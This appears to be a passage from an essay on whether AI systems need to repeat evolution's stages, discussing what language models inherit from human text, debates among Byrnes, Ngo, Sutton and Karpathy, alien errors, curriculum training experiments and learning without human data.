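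Brooks remained sceptical. The forum post *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?* quotes him, from an article by Samuel Greengard, as saying that language has nothing to do with the hard problems of robotics. That claim is difficult to defend now that two general language models lead Playground's index, ahead of every model designed only for robots. But on one real-robot test, the best of them fully completes only about one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each success takes about half an hour and costs $115.

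### What a text-trained model receives

Mathematicians took centuries to accept negative numbers, but a pupil today can learn the rules for them in a few weeks. The pupil inherits the result without repeating the history. A language model inherits far more in this way. Its training text contains the products of evolved brains, thousands of years of culture, and schools, including textbooks that teachers have arranged from easy to hard.

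If inheritance explains what language models can do, they should be good at things people write down and worse at things people do but can't describe. Mathematicians publish their proofs step by step, but hardly anyone writes down how to adjust their grip when a wet plate starts to slip, and most people couldn't if they tried. Language models are better at proving theorems than at handling dishes, which fits this prediction well.

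Robots can inherit movement skills too, but from a different kind of record. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, an expert explains that robots learned from demonstrations how to do tasks such as inserting a key or spreading peanut butter. A person guides the robot through the same task hundreds of times by remote control, and a model then learns from the recordings.

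Another explanation for the reversed order is that mathematics is easier to practise than physical skills. A computer can check many answers automatically, and wrong answers do no physical damage. Chess shows that this matters, since AlphaZero mastered it without human games years before robots could do most housework. Text therefore can't be the whole reason why abstract skills came first.

A language model can also inherit ideas from text without copying it. OpenAI's model produced proofs that no text contained. It may have inherited the concepts and methods of mathematics and combined them in new ways, as human mathematicians do.

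### Speaking before anyone listens

Language may have been especially hard to evolve. Steven Byrnes made this point in 2020 in reply to Richard Ngo's argument about easy and hard paths. Speakers have to put ideas into sounds, and listeners have to try to match those sounds to ideas, but neither behavior is useful without the other. Byrnes suspected that such chicken-and-egg problems were why evolution took so long to produce human intelligence, though he said he hadn't thought about it much. In a later essay, *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he applied the same reasoning to culture, since early humans had no reason to absorb ideas that nobody was sharing.

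In the terms of the staircase theorems, language is a leap if speaking and listening are useless without each other. A machine doesn't have to make this leap, because it can learn from the enormous amount of text people have already written. Byrnes thought GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, showed that an environment of human language was enough for a network to develop many human-like concepts.

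We don't know how large the leap to language was for our ancestors. Many animals already respond to one another's alarm calls and gestures, so speaking and listening may have improved together in small steps. Either way, a machine that learns from human text doesn't have to repeat the process.

Ngo accepted Byrnes's point and edited his essay accordingly. He also agreed that GPT-3 had made the choice of environment seem less important than he had thought. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, had expected general AI to take longer than many of his colleagues did, partly because he thought suitable environments might be hard to design. After seeing how versatile GPT-3 was, he gave this worry less weight and expected general AI sooner than he had before.

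Ngo and Byrnes still doubted that GPT-3 could reason. Ngo thought its success with language might be like a chess program's success at chess, and that training on text alone might stop producing improvements before reaching general intelligence. Byrnes blamed the network's design and expected that a better one could learn to reason from the same text.

The mathematics results of 2026 have removed the general doubt about whether language models can reason. They don't show whether text alone is enough, because developers now usually follow pretraining with reinforcement learning. The human record may give models a good enough start for practice to work, but not everything they need.

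### Which process corresponds to evolution?

Whether language models repeated evolution's work depends partly on which stage of their development we compare with evolution. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* compares the genome to the code that engineers write and a training run to a single lifetime, so the engineers' work on the code corresponds to evolution.

Byrnes was arguing against a different idea, that an automated search would design an intelligent program its programmers don't understand, much as evolution designed the brain. He pointed out that people learned to fly by studying birds and aerodynamics, not by breeding machines over many generations. He also thought automated search was best for finding programs that are complicated but quick to run. An image classifier, for example, has to capture many details about the shapes and colours of things,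 but a computer can run it thousands of times a second. A learning algorithm is the opposite, because its principles may be simple but a single test of it can take weeks.

Commenters on the essay objected that machine learning already depends on automated search far more than aircraft design does. GPT-3 could read a thousand-word article and then answer questions about it. If that counts as learning, training had produced a learning algorithm that nobody wrote, just as evolution produced brains that can learn. Another commenter argued that training shapes a network's large-scale organisation, as evolution shaped the brain's, for example by turning some of its layers into a visual system.

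Byrnes replied that what GPT-3 did while reading wasn't the right kind of learning. A person who works on a problem for months keeps building on what she has learned, whereas GPT-3's parameters stayed fixed after training. He expected automated search to choose settings within a design that people had written and broadly understood.

Byrnes's claim that people had invented every known learning algorithm now needs some qualification. In 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that a search across many simulated agents had found a reinforcement learning rule that outperformed hand-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games. People still designed the search method and the networks that expressed the rule, so Byrnes could describe this as another search within a human design.

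Hannun finds a counterpart to evolution in the research community. Researchers publish papers and software, and others keep and modify the designs that work, so successful designs persist. This resembles natural selection, although researchers can look ahead. It also fits Byrnes's comparison, in which people do the work of evolution.

The same disagreement came up in more practical terms in September 2025, when Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said in an interview that language models imitate what people say and don't learn from the consequences of their own actions. He argued that no animal learns mainly by being shown the correct output. He also said that understanding a squirrel's mind would take researchers most of the way to understanding a human one, and that language is a thin layer on top.

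Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, replied that animals don't start from nothing either. A newborn zebra can run soon after birth because it inherits most of that ability through evolution. Engineers can't practically repeat evolution, so they need another way to give a network a useful starting point. For this reason, Karpathy called pretraining "crappy evolution." He thought it produced a different kind of mind from an animal's, something like a ghost made from human documents.

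Karpathy's comparison is useful, but pretraining also resembles schooling. By Mineault and colleagues' figures, specifying all the connections in a human brain might take 10¹⁵ bits, more than 100,000 times what the genome can hold. The genome can therefore contain only general rules for growing a brain, while a pretrained network also stores a vast number of facts that no animal is born knowing, such as the capital of France. Karpathy wanted to separate the ways of thinking that a network picks up in pretraining from the facts it memorises.

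Whether pretraining is more like evolution or childhood, it depends on humans, themselves products of evolution, who designed the models and wrote the text they learn from. Language models are therefore not an example of intelligence that arose independently of our evolutionary history. They show that one particular learner can skip the early stages, but it remains an open question whether those stages had to happen somewhere first.

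### Errors no animal would make

A machine that skips stages may also miss what those stages would have taught it. Mineault and colleagues connect this to the "alien errors" of AI systems. Animals had to pick out predators, prey and mates against changing backgrounds, while image classifiers learned directly from labelled photographs, in which the background often indicates what the object is. The researchers argue that alien errors matter even when they are rare. A self-driving car that has fewer accidents than human drivers might still be unacceptable if it occasionally swerved off the road and hit a child playing in a yard.

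They also expect these systems to be bad at balancing several goals. Engineers usually combine goals into one score by giving each a weight. For Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics (don't harm humans, obey orders, protect yourself), the score would be

L = β₁ · Law₁ + β₂ · Law₂ + β₃ · Law₃,

where each β is a weight. Such a formula can easily let one goal dominate the rest. Suppose that harming a person costs 1,000 points and obeying an order earns one. A robot then gains by harming someone if this lets it obey 1,001 more orders, although Asimov meant the first law always to override the second. A thirsty zebra near a river full of crocodiles faces a similar conflict, and zebras mostly handle it well.

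Yet natural selection also uses a single score, reproductive success. Zebras weigh thirst against danger because either dehydration or a crocodile can stop them from having more foals. This suggests that what matters is an environment where neglecting any important need lowers the score. Engineers could build such an environment and put an agent in it without any earlier stages.

Mineault and colleagues hope that social stages would make machines easier to align with human values, and compare this to the domestication of dogs. But dogs and humans inherited many of the same brain circuits from a common ancestor. An artificial agent would share only some of our ancestors' tasks, and might solve them in quite different ways.

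They propose several tests of their curriculum:

- **New surroundings.** Show the system familiar objects with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting and viewpoints, such as a cow on a beach, and check whether it makes the same mistakes as people.
- **Conflicting goals.** Make it choose between rewards and risks, or divide limited resources between tasks, and compare its choices with those of animals and humans.
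- **Inheritance.** Measure how much faster each new generation learns than a system that starts from scratch, and whether it keeps the old skills.
- **Compression.** Measure how small the artificial genome can be without losing the abilities it encodes.

The first comparison would be between systems trained through the curriculum and systems trained directly on the final tasks. This can't isolate the effect of the stages, because the curriculum group also gets more varied experience. A third group should train on all the same tasks in random order. If its errors were as humanlike as the curriculum group's, the variety of tasks would be responsible, rather than their order. The experiments with Avida and star-shaped puzzles suggest that this is a serious possibility.

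Nobody seems to have put a system through the full evolutionary curriculum, but in 2025 Zejin Lu, Tim Kietzmann and colleagues tested one based on child development. They trained image classifiers on pictures that changed as a child's eyesight does, from blurred, faint and nearly colourless to sharp and colourful. Like people, these classifiers relied more on shape and less on texture than networks trained the usual way, and they were better at recognising distorted pictures. This is encouraging for staged training, although the stages came from infancy and not from evolution.

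More data can have a similar effect without stages. In 2021 Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that classifiers trained on very large image collections matched or exceeded human accuracy on most kinds of distorted images. Their mistakes had also become more like people's but still differed considerably.

A more recent example comes from simulated robot tests described in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, from the Chinese outlet 新智元. Four leading language models followed instructions and understood space better than specialised robot models, but were worse at complex movements such as opening doors and pouring. One language model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it very awkwardly. When the researchers told it to grasp the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands.

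A person who had carried pots since childhood would not need this advice, so the mistake fits the idea that skipped experience leaves gaps. But one sentence corrected it, so the machine doesn't need to repeat the missing stage to fill this gap. Gaps in balance or touch may be harder to fill with words.

### Learning without human data

Researchers could directly separate skipping from inheriting by training a system without human text, pictures, demonstrations or models pretrained on them. If it became broadly intelligent, inherited results would not be necessary. Researchers could then compare versions rewarded for simpler abilities with versions rewarded only for the final one, as Lenski and colleagues did with EQU. If the versions rewarded only for the final ability also succeeded, the need for an incremental path would be in doubt.

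A failure would be much harder to interpret, because it could result from a lack of human data, a poor environment, an unsuitable network or too little computation.

AlphaZero meets the condition for board games. In 2021, DeepMind made a broader attempt by training agents in a simulated three-dimensional world called XLand. The agents trained on about 700,000 different games in 4,000 layouts, without any human demonstrations. A program kept choosing games that were neither too easy nor too hard for them. After training, they could often make progress in new games, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag, but they had not learned language or mathematics.

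In 2025 Danijar Hafner and colleagues reported that their program Dreamer had learned to find diamonds in the game Minecraft without human demonstrations or a curriculum. A player has to gather wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, and make better tools before digging for diamonds. But the researchers rewarded the intermediate steps, much as in the Avida environment with nine rewards. Dreamer received a reward the first time it reached each of twelve milestones in a game, ending with the diamond.

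Absolute Zero doesn't meet the condition because it starts from a pretrained language model. It tests whether a machine can keep learning without human lessons after it has already inherited a great deal from human text.

Systems that learn without human data have become very good at games, while the ones that do research mathematics start from human text. No system has yet become generally intelligent without learning from human text. This is only weak evidence that such text is necessary. It is plentiful and works well, so developers have spent far more on models that use it.

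Researchers could also remove part of what language models inherit from human text. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered texts about dangerous biology out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. These models knew much less about that subject than models trained on unfiltered data but did about as well on others, so they had not worked out the missing knowledge from the rest of the text. But biology depends on experiments that a language model can't perform. Mathematics would be a more revealing subject to remove, because a learner with a proof checker could in principle rediscover it.
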